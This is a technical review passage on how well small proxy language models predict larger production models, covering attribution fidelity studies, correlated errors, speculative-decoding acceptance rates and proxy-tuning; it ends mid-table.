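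Koh and colleagues tested the rBridge score on six benchmarks of mathematics, science, common sense and coding. They compared a 1-billion-parameter model with models of 13 and 32 billion parameters, at equal numbers of training tokens from the same data source. Curves fitted to the score accounted for 83% to 87% of the variation in the larger models' results, and forecasts on held-out checkpoints were off by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on average. The relationship held after supervised fine-tuning that only the larger model received. Part of the fit is to be expected, because both models improve with training and any two rising curves correlate. But the small model's accuracy also rises with training on some benchmarks, and accuracy was a much worse predictor than the rBridge score.

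In a harder test, rBridge ranked 25 training datasets by how good a 1.2-billion-parameter model each would produce. Using proxies of under 100 million parameters, it ordered 80.8% of the dataset pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It needed less than a hundredth of the compute that the best earlier measure needed for the same accuracy.

rBridge doesn't use layer structure, so it is another case where a proxy succeeds without sharing the larger model's layer structure. But it forecasts a total, in which errors on single problems cancel out, and a prediction about one prompt doesn't have that advantage. The method may still help with single prompts, because a small model's probabilities for a well-written reply carried information that its own replies did not. Koh and colleagues tested this only on whole benchmarks.

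## Released models compared prompt by prompt

Released models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of layer structure. But anyone can run them on the same prompts and compare the answers one by one, which indicates how good a proxy a user can expect from picking an existing model. The most detailed comparison of this kind comes from Chlenski and colleagues at Meta, who ran eleven models on the same reading-comprehension questions.

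### Eleven models and 27,516 deletions

The eleven models were Qwen 2.5 at 0.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters; Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick; OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1; and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. All were post-trained as assistants. The researchers left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their interfaces provide no log-probabilities.

Qwen's configuration files list 24, 36, 28 and 48 layers for the four Qwen models in order of size, so the 3B model is deeper than the 7B one. The two Llama 70B models have the same layer structure and width. Among the models whose structure is public, no two have the same layer structure but different widths, and OpenAI and Google have not published layer counts for theirs. The comparison therefore cannot test a same-depth proxy, but it shows how much agreement is possible without one.

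The main test used BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that each come with a short passage. The prompt told the model to reply only "true" or "false". The researchers computed the log-odds of "true" against "false" directly from the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply, adding together spelling variants such as "True" and "TRUE". They then deleted one sentence of the prompt, ran the model again and recorded how much the log-odds changed. Across 3,270 prompts, they made 27,516 deletions per model, some of which removed the question itself or part of the instructions.

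Hosted models return only the 19 most probable tokens. If a model gives "true" nearly all the probability, "false" may be missing from the list, which leaves the log-odds undefined. Chlenski and colleagues dropped these cases from the BoolQ results. This typically left only 75% of the deletions for pairs that included GPT-4.1, and the dropped ones were those on which a hosted model was most confident.

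### Why a straight line is the right test

The log-odds ℓ are a linear function of the model's final hidden state z, namely z · v, where v = u_true − u_false is the difference between the output vectors for the two answers. (Adding up spelling variants makes this an approximation, but a close one.) If deleting a sentence changes the state from z to z′, the attribution of that sentence is

Δℓ = (z − z′) · v = ‖Δz‖ ‖v‖ cos θ,

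where θ is the angle between the change Δz and the direction v. A sentence can move the hidden state a long way and still have no effect on the answer, if it moves the state at right angles to v.

Take the matrix A that would map the proxy's final state z_S to the production model's z_T, and suppose that it also lines up their answer directions, so that Aᵀv_T ≈ c·v_S for some constant c. Then

ℓ_T = z_T · v_T ≈ (A z_S) · v_T = z_S · (Aᵀ v_T) ≈ c · ℓ_S.

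The same steps give Δℓ_T ≈ c · Δℓ_S. If we plot one model's log-odds against the other's, with one point per prompt, the points should fall on a straight line. The squared correlation r² measures how closely they do:

r² = [Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ)]² / [Σ(x_i − x̄)² · Σ(y_i − ȳ)²].

A curved relationship would lower r² even if the proxy ranked every prompt correctly. That does not seem to have happened, since rank correlations between the models' log-odds followed r² closely.

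### Models agreed on answers more than on reasons

Over all 55 pairs, median prediction fidelity on BoolQ was 0.718 and median attribution fidelity was 0.451. In a typical pair, a linear function of one model's log-odds accounts for 72% of the variation in the other's, but the same kind of function accounts for only 45% of the variation in the effects of the deletions.

The two Llama 70B models agreed best, at 0.956 for predictions and 0.826 for attributions. They share layer topology, width and developer, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the three. Among the five models the researchers ran on their own hardware, Qwen 7B and 14B agreed best, at 0.795 and 0.561, even though one has 28 layers and the other 48. GPT-4o's log-odds were slightly closer to those of Llama 3.3 70B (prediction fidelity 0.852) than to those of GPT-4.1 (0.838), although OpenAI developed both GPT models.

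The 0.5B Qwen model agreed poorly with every other model, including the other Qwen models. Its log-odds on questions whose correct answer is "true" largely overlapped with those on questions whose correct answer is "false", so it was of little use as a predictor. A proxy evidently needs some minimum ability at the task before its other similarities to the production model can help.

To interpret an attribution fidelity of 0.451, we need to know what values meaningless agreement and perfect agreement would give. For the lower limit, the researchers shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position in the prompt, the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. This removed any link between the attributions and the content of the sentences, but an r² of 0.175 remained. Almost all of it came from deleting the question, which shifts both models away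 from their original answers. For passage sentences alone, r² was 0.404 before shuffling and 0.017 after, so the models did respond to the content in partly similar ways.

For the upper limit, they ran every model five more times. The open models reproduced their results exactly, while the attributions from two runs of GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.953, and those of GPT-4.1 had 0.958. If each measurement is a stable signal plus independent noise, the correlation ρ between two runs is the share of the variance that is signal. Noise in both models then limits their agreement to

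r² ≤ ρ_S · ρ_T,

which is 0.953 × 0.958 = 0.913 for the two GPT models, the lowest limit of any pair. Correcting every pair for noise raises the median attribution fidelity only from 0.451 to 0.455. Changes over time had a larger effect for one model. Gemini gave identical outputs in all five repeats, but their correlation with its attributions from about two months earlier was only 0.925, because the hosted service had changed in the meantime.

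Median attribution fidelity fell to 0.168 when the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences. On WinoGrande, where the model fills a blank with one of two options, agreement was low for both predictions (0.224) and attributions (0.152).

A separate experiment replaced the original system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's message, with ten alternatives. It used 400 items from ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. Average prediction fidelity rose from 0.385 to 0.480, but the shifts in log-odds caused by the new prompts had an average r² of only 0.092 between models. Even GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose log-odds agreed at 0.840 under the new prompts, had an r² of 0.095 for the shifts. A new prompt's effect on a proxy is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the production model for any given item, even if the two models usually give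 the same answers.

Models with similar internals could also have different attributions. Attention to each sentence had a median r² of 0.904 between the open models, but one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions. The size of the change in the hidden state, ‖Δz‖, also agreed well between models (0.843), but the angle between that change and v did not (0.201). Much of the agreement on size arises because deleting an instruction greatly changes every model's hidden state. On passage sentences alone, agreement on size was 0.599. For those sentences, however, the size of the change in one model explained 42.5% of the variation in how strongly the same deletion affected another model's answer, ignoring the direction of the effect.

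### How much of the agreement comes from knowing the right answer

A short calculation gives an idea of how much questions with clear right answers can inflate r². Suppose half the questions have the answer "true". Each model's log-odds average +d on those questions and −d on the others, with a standard deviation of s inside each group, and inside each group the two models are unrelated. The covariance between them is d² and each model's variance is d² + s², so

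r = d² / (d² + s²).

With d = 2s, r is 0.8 and r² is 0.64, not far below the median in the study. Chlenski and colleagues checked for this by recalculating both kinds of fidelity within each group. The table gives the medians over the 55 pairs.

| BoolQ prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity | Pairs in which prediction fidelity is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 |
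| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 |
| Both models right, "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 |
| Both models right, "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 |

Splitting the prompts by correct answer reduces the gap between the two kinds of fidelity from 0.267 to 0.070 for prompts whose answer is "true" and slightly reverses it for those whose answer is "false". Attribution fidelity hardly changes, because an attribution is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, so any constant offset between the groups cancels.

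On prompts that both models get right, attribution fidelity is the higher of the two measures by a wide margin. Part of this reversal comes from how the prompts were selected. Keeping only those on which both log-odds have the correct sign narrows the range, which tends to lower r² even if the underlying relationship is the same. The researchers therefore present these rows as a diagnostic to read alongside the pooled results.

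A proxy that agrees with the production model mainly because both answer correctly can still help predict answers to factual questions, but someone with an answer key could make many of the same predictions without the proxy. Other behaviours, such as whether a model will comply with a borderline request, have no right answer that would lead two models to agree, so the values within each group are probably a better guide to how well a proxy can predict them.

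Prediction was also worst on the prompts where a model is closest to switching its answer, which is where users would most want help. The researchers sorted the prompts by how far the four Qwen models' log-odds were from zero on average, then compared the Qwen models with each other. Average prediction fidelity was 0.75 in the most confident fifth of the prompts and 0.03 in the least confident fifth. The narrow range of log-odds in the least confident fifth again explains some of the difference.

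Post-training seems to produce much of the signal these comparisons rely on. In the post-trained Qwen models, the log-odds for "true" and "false" questions were further apart at larger sizes. In the base versions, the median log-odds for both groups stayed near zero at every size. If this pattern holds generally, a base model would be a poor proxy for an assistant on this task, whatever its layer structure.

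### Picking out the sentence that GPT-4o relies on

Fidelity varies widely between prompts, so Chlenski and colleagues looked for a way to identify prompts on which a proxy's explanation can be trusted. They used Qwen 14B as the proxy and GPT-4o as the production model. For each prompt, they measured how strongly Qwen's answer depended on the passage sentence that supported it most, then separated out the third of the prompts with the strongest dependence. On those prompts, the two models had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest. Within that top third, a sentence picked at random would have matched GPT-4o's most influential sentence 29% of the time, and the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched it 63% of the time.

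This test doesn't use the production model, so a user can run it before paying for any calls. It also worked for all six hosted models (76–86% against 43–53%) and with Llama 8B as the proxy (70–84% against 42–48%). On Qwen's top third, the hosted models matched one another 78% of the time, no more often than Qwen matched most of them. The proxy's confidence could not replace this test, since Qwen matched the hosted models on 57% of the prompts where it was most confident and on 61% of the others.

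The method works mainly for "true" answers, which made up 82–86% of the selected prompts. One sentence of the passage usually states a "true" answer directly, whereas a "false" answer often depends on something the passage leaves out, which deleting sentences cannot reveal. Qwen, the proxy, also did not explain mistakes it did not share. When a hosted model was wrong, it matched Qwen on 66–80% of the selected prompts if Qwen made the same mistake, but on only 40–49% if Qwen was right.

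The researchers caution that their findings concern which parts of the input matter on one benchmark, not the mechanism inside either model. Their tasks had fixed answers, while most people use these models to write free text. Deleting sentences can also produce prompts unlike those the model normally receives. The researchers disclose that language models wrote most of their code and most of the appendices on the answer split and the case study, and that people then checked and edited the output.

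### A more favourable result from an easier test

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, are more optimistic about using cheap models to explain costly ones. They report that explanations made with a cheap proxy had over 90% of the fidelity of those made with the costly model itself, at about 11% of the cost. Their twelve models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 and two of Llama 3.1. As proxies for GPT-4o, Qwen 7B and 14B both passed 90% on all six tasks for which the paper compares them. As in the Meta study, the models varied in depth, developer and ability at once.

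The study used LIME and Kernel SHAP, two established methods for explaining a model's output. Each method makes many copies of a prompt (here 1,000) with different parts removed, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple formula that predicts the output from the parts that remain. The formula's weights serve as the explanation. To save money, Liu and colleagues fitted the formula to the proxy's outputs, then counted how often it predicted the costly model's output on such copies. The 90% is this accuracy divided by the accuracy of a formula fitted to the costly model itself.

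This measure is more lenient than r² between attributions. Suppose GPT-4o still calls a film review positive in 85% of the altered copies, and a formula fitted to GPT-4o is right on 92% of them. A formula that always outputs "positive" would be right on 85%, which is about 92% of the fitted formula's accuracy. The proxy's formula can therefore have high accuracy even if it weights the review's words quite differently from GPT-4o's formula.

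The screening steps remove many of the harder cases as well. Before using a proxy for a task, Liu and colleagues compute

d = q_proxy − 0.9 · q_costly

on up to 50 prompts, where q is the accuracy of each model's formula. They accept the proxy only if the average of d is above zero with 99% confidence. Then, for every new prompt, they run both models once and use the proxy's explanation only if the two give the same answer. Otherwise they pay for an explanation from the costly model. Chlenski and colleagues' median of 0.451, by contrast, covers every pair of models and includes prompts on which they disagree. When those researchers kept only prompts that both models answered correctly, the median rose to 0.586.

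The check on each prompt requires the larger model's answer, so the method can reduce the cost of explaining an answer but cannot predict one.

In one of two practical tests of how useful the explanations are, Liu and colleagues removed as many worked examples as possible from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90% of its performance. On average over eight tasks, they could remove 60.5% of the examples using GPT-4o's own explanations, 55.4% using the proxy's, and 45.9% by deleting at random. The paper describes the proxy as reaching 91.7% of GPT-4o's result, but the proxy's improvement over random deletion was about 65% of GPT-4o's.

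The proxy did better at finding examples planted to mislead the model. On a sentiment task, removing the examples it identified restored GPT-4o's accuracy to 94.0%. Using GPT-4o's own explanations to choose the examples gave 94.2%, and deleting examples at random gave 87.1%. A proxy may therefore be good enough to find a seriously harmful part of a prompt but less reliable at ranking parts that make only a small difference.

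### Do models make the same mistakes?

To predict a model's failures, a proxy must get the same questions wrong, preferably in the same way. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used data from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time on average, against 12.7% if wrong answers were chosen at random. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, they matched 60% of the time, against 33% at random.

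These figures do not mean that the models share a common origin. Some wrong options are simply more tempting than others, and any question with a mistake in its answer key would lead good models to the same "wrong" answer. Kim and colleagues therefore used a regression to estimate which properties go along with more matching errors. For the Hugging Face models, the estimated rate of matching, in percentage points, is roughly

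39.8 + 6.6 (same company) + 7.6 (same architecture) − 2.2·g + 1.4·a₁ + 1.3·a₂ + 2.3·a₁a₂,

leaving out some smaller terms. Here a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies, g is their difference in size, and all three count standard deviations from the average.

If both models are two standard deviations above average in accuracy, the last three terms add about 14 points, as much as sharing both a company and an architecture. If one is two standard deviations above average and the other is one below, the same terms subtract about 3 points. A weak model is thus a worse proxy for a strong production model, even on questions that both get wrong. On HELM, where the regression had no data on architecture, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, while raising both accuracies by one standard deviation from the average added about 14.

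The 7.6 points for architecture are weak evidence about the effect of layer topology. The architecture label is the name of a software class, and one class covers Llama models with 32 and 80 layers and models from DeepSeek and the Falcon developers. Many of the 349 models are also further-trained versions of the same few base models, so two models with the same label often share most of their trained weights. The estimates are probably less certain than they look because each model appears in 348 of the 60,726 pairs.

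Public information about a model's origins can also mislead. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. Someone looking for a proxy could find a very close match outside the production model's official family, but only by comparing answers.

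Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, took family out of the comparison. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with those in the same band from other developers. Their measure of similarity is a chance-corrected agreement that uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top answers. Observed agreement is the average over questions of Σ_o p₁(o)·p₂(o), the chance that the two models would choose the same option o if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Expected agreement for a test with k options per question is

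c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂)/(k − 1),

where p̄ is the average probability that a model gives to the correct option. With two options and fully confident models, this is the accuracy-based baseline for yes/no questions. A model compared with itself scores below 1 unless it is certain of every answer, for the same reason that two runs of a model that samples its answers will not always agree.

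Goel and colleagues found that similarity between models rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used, even though they compared only models from different developers. Answers to harder questions were only slightly more similar, so they do not think difficulty explains the trend. The trend was stronger among models that had been through instruction tuning, a common form of post-training.

They also looked briefly at Mamba, a design whose layers carry a fixed-size summary of the earlier text instead of using attention. They tentatively conclude that this change in architecture may not be enough to make a model's mistakes more distinctive. The evidence is weak, but it directly concerns the type of layer, and it doesn't support the idea that models need the same kind of layers to fail on the same questions.

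### Family, ability, and questions only the smaller model gets right

The table uses the Meta study for a rough comparison of median fidelity between the 13 pairs of models from the same family and the 42 pairs from different families. BoolQ and WinoGrande use r², while RACE (school reading-comprehension exams) and ANLI use a version of r² for tasks with more than two possible answers. Values are therefore comparable only within a row.

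| Benchmark | Prediction, same family | Prediction, different families | Attribution, same family | Attribution, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.710 | 0.726 | 0.489 | 0.439 |
| WinoGrande | 0.150 | 0.237 | 0.077 | 0.167 |
| RACE | 0.780 | 0.795 | 0.394 | 0.320 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 0.477 | 0.534 | 0.371 | 0.307 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 0.429 | 0.456 | 0.304 | 0.247 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 0.492 | 0.530 | 0.326 | 0.259 |

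On every benchmark, a model's answers were slightly harder to predict from a sibling's answers than from an unrelated model's. This is probably because siblings in this study often differ greatly in size, as Qwen 0.5B and 14B do, while many unrelated pairs consist of two large, capable models. Attributions agreed better within families on every benchmark except WinoGrande. These differences are suggestive at best, because there are only 13 sibling pairs from three families. Together with the leaderboard results, they indicate that similar ability matters more than family for predicting answers, while family may also help somewhat in predicting reasons and specific mistakes. None of these analyses includes the number of layers as a variable, so they don't measure the effect of depth.

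The smaller model in a family can also be right where the larger one is wrong, and it is hard to tell from published scores how often this happens. If the smaller model answers a share a_S of the questions correctly and the larger one a share a_L, the share that only the smaller model gets right can lie anywhere between max(0, a_S − a_L) and min(a_S, 1 − a_L). Kim and colleagues list accuracies of 58% for Qwen 2.5 32B and 60% for the 72B model. With those scores, the share that only the 32B model gets right could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. If the two models' errors were independent, it would be about 23%.

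An experiment by Goel and colleagues gives a rough measure of how often a small model is right when a larger one is wrong, for models that are not necessarily siblings. They paired four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three of 7 to 9 billion and tested all twelve pairs on 15 language tasks. After fine-tuning on the tasks, the small models averaged 79.2% and the large ones 86.3%. Goel and colleagues estimate a ceiling of 89.2% for combining both models' knowledge. If that ceiling counts every item that at least one model answered correctly, as the description suggests, the small model alone was right on 2.9% of the items. If the models' errors were independent, that share would have been 10.9%.

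The same figures imply that both models were wrong on 10.8% of the items. The large model therefore failed on 52% of the items the small model got wrong, but on only 3.7% of the items the small model got right. The small model's mistakes would have been useful warnings, although nearly half would have been false alarms. These averages probably overstate how well a proxy would work within a single task, because some tasks were harder than others for both models. Both models had also been trained on the task itself, which is not usually true of a production model and an off-the-shelf proxy.

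## Token-by-token agreement in speculative decoding

Speculative decoding, a technique for running large models faster, compares a small model with a large one at every token, whereas comparing final answers gives only a few numbers per prompt. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the production model checks them, so the draft model acts as a proxy, at least over short stretches. Engineers record how many predictions the production model accepts because the system's speed depends on it. These records also measure how closely the small model's next-token distribution matches the large one's.

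### How the production model checks a draft

A language model has to run all its layers once for every token it writes. Reading several tokens that are already there takes about as long as writing one, since the model can process them in parallel. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias and, independently, Chen and colleagues built speculative decoding on this fact in 2023. As Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance Is Not Speed*, describe it, one round works as follows:

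1. The draft model writes a few tokens, drawing each from its own distribution q.
2. The production model reads all of them in one pass and computes its own distribution p at each position.
3. Going from left to right, the system accepts each drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, the system throws away the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token from a distribution proportional to max(0, p − q). If it has accepted every drafted token, it draws one extra token from p.

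The chance that the draft model proposes x and the system accepts it is q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). Adding this up over the vocabulary gives the acceptance rate at that position:

α = Σ_x min(p(x), q(x)) = 1 − ½ Σ_x |p(x) − q(x)|.

The term after the minus sign is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. The rule leaves the production model's output distribution unchanged. A drafted token is rejected with probability 1 − α, and its replacement is x with probability max(0, p(x) − q(x))/(1 − α). The total probability of x is therefore min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)), which equals p(x).

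If a production model again gives "yes" 51% and "no" 49%, a draft model that gives them 99% and 1% has an acceptance rate of 0.51 + 0.01 = 52%. A draft model that gives them 49% and 51% has an acceptance rate of 98%, although its top answer differs from the production model's. The second draft model therefore scores better on acceptance rate, as it does on KL divergence.

Many systems instead use greedy decoding, in which both models always pick their most probable token. The system then accepts a drafted token only if it matches the production model's choice, so the acceptance rate, α, equals top-1 agreement. The two measures can respond differently to temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random when raised. In *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, Meng (2026) found that raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the rate at which drafted tokens matched the production model's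 top choice from 91.7% to 83.6%, but lowered α only from 92.7% to 91.5%.

### Acceptance rates of independent drafts

Many drafters now in use are not independent proxies. Wang and colleagues distinguish standalone drafts, complete small models that see only the text, from dedicated drafters, which read the production model's hidden states. The dedicated drafter EAGLE-3 for Llama 3.1 8B is a single layer that reads hidden states from a low, a middle and a high layer of the 8B model. It cannot run without that model, so its acceptance rate doesn't measure how well a separate model would predict the 8B model.

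The table lists only standalone drafts. The first four rows come from Wang and colleagues, who averaged over six sets of tasks. The last two come from Meng, who used 500 mathematics problems and a lower temperature, so rates are comparable only within each group. Assuming the rate is the same at every position, the rate per token is the value of a that solves a + a² + … + a^γ = accepted tokens, where γ is the number of drafted tokens. The layer counts come from the models' published configuration files.

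| Draft | Production model | Layers | Accepted per round | Rate per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B | 28 and 36 | 2.92 of 6 | 80% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 8B | 28 and 36 | 3.60 of 6 | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 16 and 32 | 3.57 of 6 | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 16 and 32 | 1.84 of 6 | 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 28 and 28 | 3.94 of 5 | 92% |
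| Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 28 and 28 | 2.67 of 5 | 80% |

The R1-Distill models are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the written reasoning of its R1 model. The two Llama rows use the same draft model, and their production models have the same layers and width. The production models differ mainly in their later training, and the rate falls from 85% for the ordinary Llama model to 67% for the R1 version. Part of that drop may come from the text, since the R1 version writes out long reasoning and the ordinary model does not.

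Meng's pairs avoid that problem because both drafts predict the same production model. Both also have 28 layers, like the production model. The draft with DeepSeek's reasoning training reached 92%, while the one Qwen had trained as a general assistant reached 80%. The same depth evidently did not make up for different training. But Meng had no draft with the matching training but a different number of layers, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the shared depth helped at all.

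Agreement also depends heavily on the draft's general quality as a language model. *Speculative Decoding Scaling Laws (SDSL)* (Bozorgkhoo and Molybog, 2026) estimated acceptance rates on HellaSwag for ten drafts, each paired with thirteen production models, and all 130 rates were between 52% and 79%. The draft's perplexity was the strongest predictor of the acceptance rate. With Meta's OPT 66B as the production model, the rate rose from 71.2% for the 125M OPT draft to 78.5% for the 2.7B one, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

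Bozorgkhoo and Molybog's tables also allow a rough test of whether a draft model does better when it shares a family with the production model. OPT 2.7B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B have similar perplexities, at 17.4 and 17.9. The OPT draft led by 1.7 points on OPT 66B, and the Qwen draft led by 2.2 points on Qwen 2.5 72B. But the Qwen draft also led by about 2.2 points on Llama 3 70B, which belongs to neither family, so any advantage from family is small here. The cross-family figures are approximate because the production model's text had to be converted into the draft's tokens.

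Perplexity predicts acceptance well, but Yan, Agarwal and Venkataraman (2024), in *Decoding Speculative Decoding*, found little correlation between acceptance and a draft model's accuracy on tasks. Their explanation is that most tokens in a sentence are not content words and have little effect on whether an answer is right. This would explain why perplexity, which counts every token, predicts acceptance better than task accuracy, which can depend on very few. A high acceptance rate may therefore consist largely of agreement on grammar, punctuation and stock phrases.

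Acceptance rates depend on the kind of text. *SimpleTool* (2026), which describes a system for making models call software functions, reports acceptance rates above 93% and gives 70–85% as typical for general text. Function calls have a rigid format, and a 1.5B draft gained only one or two points over a 0.5B one. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that the type of task predicted acceptance better than a token's position in the draft. Which OPT draft does better can also depend on the task. With OPT 13B as the production model, the 350M draft did worse than the 125M one on news summaries in *BASS* (2024), but better on HellaSwag in Bozorgkhoo and Molybog's tables.

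### Does a draft with the same layers do better?

Engineers have a strong reason not to use drafts with the production model's layer structure, because a draft that deep would lose much of the time that speculative decoding is meant to save. Yan and colleagues built models of about 350 million parameters with between 4 and 24 layers, and found that the time per token grew in proportion to the number of layers, while doubling the width hardly changed it. Tests of drafts with the production model's layer structure are therefore rare, and comparing them with other drafts depends on whether the drafts are matched by parameter count or by time per token.

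Yan and colleagues came closest to varying depth alone. They cut Llama 7B down to two drafts of 1.3 billion parameters, one with 24 layers and a width of 2,048, the other with 12 layers and a width of 2,560, and gave both the same small amount of further training. The deeper draft had only 3% more tokens accepted, and the shallower one took 49% less time per token. *BASS* also included two drafts that differed in depth but were trained on the same data for the same number of tokens. The deeper one again had the higher acceptance rate, but it was also more accurate, so its advantage could come from ability. Neither comparison included a draft as deep as the production model.

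In *Matryoshka Language Model Suites*, Godey and Artzi (2026) trained two models of the same depth, though for a different purpose. The models have 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, with 28 layers each and widths of 1,728 and 2,560. They were trained independently, with the same tokenizer, settings and 35 billion tokens of data. Godey and Artzi also trained a nested suite, in which the smaller model forms the first part of the larger one. The nested models of the same two sizes have 34 and 39 layers.

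By the end of training, top-1 agreement was 5.7% higher for the nested pair than for the same-depth pair. Sharing most of the layers' weights and training the small model to match the large one's outputs together led to higher agreement than equal depth did. The experiment had no independently trained pair of unequal depth at these sizes, so it doesn't show whether equal depth helps.

MatFormer, an earlier nested design, keeps the depth fixed and narrows only the feed-forward blocks. *MatFormer* (2023) reports that its small models were up to 11.5% more consistent with the largest one than independently trained models were. Shared weights and joint training thus improved consistency even when the small and large models had the same depth.

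*NarrowSpec* (2026), the one direct test of draft width, halved the width of dedicated EAGLE-3 and DFlash drafters and lost at most 3.0% in acceptance. These drafters receive the production model's hidden states, so the result doesn't show how much width an independent proxy needs.

### From one token to a whole response

A high acceptance rate is only weak evidence that a proxy running on its own would write the same response. In speculative decoding, the system replaces each rejected token before the draft model continues, so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. A proxy running alone continues from its own mistakes, so its text can drift further from the production model's as the response gets longer.

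In Meng's data, the better draft took about 765 rounds per problem, and on average the system did not accept 1.06 of the five tokens drafted in each round. A round can lose at most five tokens, so at least 21% of rounds must have included a rejection, or at least 160 corrections per problem. Meng also found that acceptance did not fall over the first 12,000 tokens of a response, but the production model was correcting the draft throughout.

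The acceptance figures also overrepresent easy text. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) defines the acceptance rate at each position as conditional on acceptance of all earlier tokens in the draft. Suppose half the rounds fall in easy passages with a 99% acceptance rate and half in hard passages with a 60% rate. The average is 79.5% at the first position but 94% among the rounds that reach the fifth, because most of the hard rounds have ended by then. *REAL Loss* (2026) adds that accepted tokens follow a distribution proportional to min(p, q), which differs from both the draft model's and the production model's.

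To see how quickly small differences add up, suppose both models decode greedily and agree on 95% of tokens, independently at each position. The chance that n tokens in a row all match is

0.95ⁿ,

which is about 36% for 20 tokens and 0.6% for 100. To have an even chance of matching for 100 tokens, the two models would need to agree on 99.3% of them.

In practice, agreement is not independent from token to token, which can considerably change the chance of a long exact match. If the models agree on 99% of tokens for half the prompts and 91% for the other half, the average is still 95%, but the chance of matching for 100 tokens is about 18%. Almost all of the exact matches come from the first group. Someone who could tell the two groups apart would know when to expect the proxy to reproduce the text.

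Sampling makes exact matches even rarer. The acceptance rule links the draft model's random choice to the production model's so that the two match as often as possible. If the models instead sample independently, they can pick different tokens even when they are identical and α is 100%, just as two runs of one model can.

### Different words, same behaviour

Most users need a proxy to agree with the deployed model at the tokens that decide the behaviour, but they don't need it to reproduce the text word for word. "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, but I won't assist" are both refusals, though they differ from the first token. One extra "not" can reverse an answer even when every other token matches.

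*R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports that most tokens from small and large reasoning models are either identical or differ only in neutral ways, such as an abbreviation or a turn of phrase. Only a small fraction change the course of the reasoning. The R2R system uses the large model for those tokens and the small one for most of the rest. It was more accurate than the 14B R1 model while using an average of 5.6 billion active parameters per token.

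Draft models are least reliable at tokens that seem likely to be decisive. In Meng's experiment, greedy agreement was at least 93% on numbers and operators. On words such as "wait", "however" and "check", which often introduce a change of direction, α was 78.8% for the draft with matching reasoning training and 44.4% for the other. A proxy could therefore agree with the deployed model on nearly all the arithmetic but change direction at different points.

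Wang and colleagues tested how whole responses change under five relaxed rules, which accept some draft tokens that the strict rule would reject. With the two small Qwen3 draft models, these rules raised the number of tokens per round by about a quarter. They did not significantly lengthen responses in any of 60 comparisons, but accuracy fell by at least two points in 10 of the 50 comparisons with graded answers. With Llama 3.2 1B drafting for R1-Distill-Llama 8B, responses to questions about long documents became up to 3.28 times as long, and accuracy fell in 20 of 25 comparisons.

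The wording from the Qwen3 draft models was thus mostly harmless, even though they differ in depth from the production model. But the production model still checked every token.

### Proxy-tuning: moving the effect of post-training between sizes

The drop in acceptance when two models have different post-training raises the question of whether post-training changes small and large models in the same way. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, tested this indirectly with a method called proxy-tuning. They took a small model before and after post-training, computed how post-training had changed the score of every possible next token, and added that change to the scores of a large model without post-training:

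s(t) = s_large(t) + [s_small, tuned(t) − s_small, untuned(t)].

Converting the new scores to probabilities gives the large model's original probabilities, multiplied by the ratio of the tuned to the untuned small model's probabilities and rescaled to add up to one. If post-training raised the probability of an apology tenfold relative to another token in the small model, the combined system raises it tenfold relative to that token in the large model. The result exactly matches a post-trained large model if post-training would have changed the large model's scores by the same amounts, apart from a constant shared by all tokens.

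Liu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B and its chat version to steer the untuned 13B and 70B models. The three sizes share a tokenizer and a developer, but have 32, 40 and 80 layers. On average over five tests, the method closed 91.1% of the gap between the untuned model and Meta's chat version at 13B, and 88.1% at 70B. The table gives the results for 70B and for the 7B chat model alone.

| Test | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat | 7B chat |
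|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (win rate on open-ended instructions) | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 82.5 |
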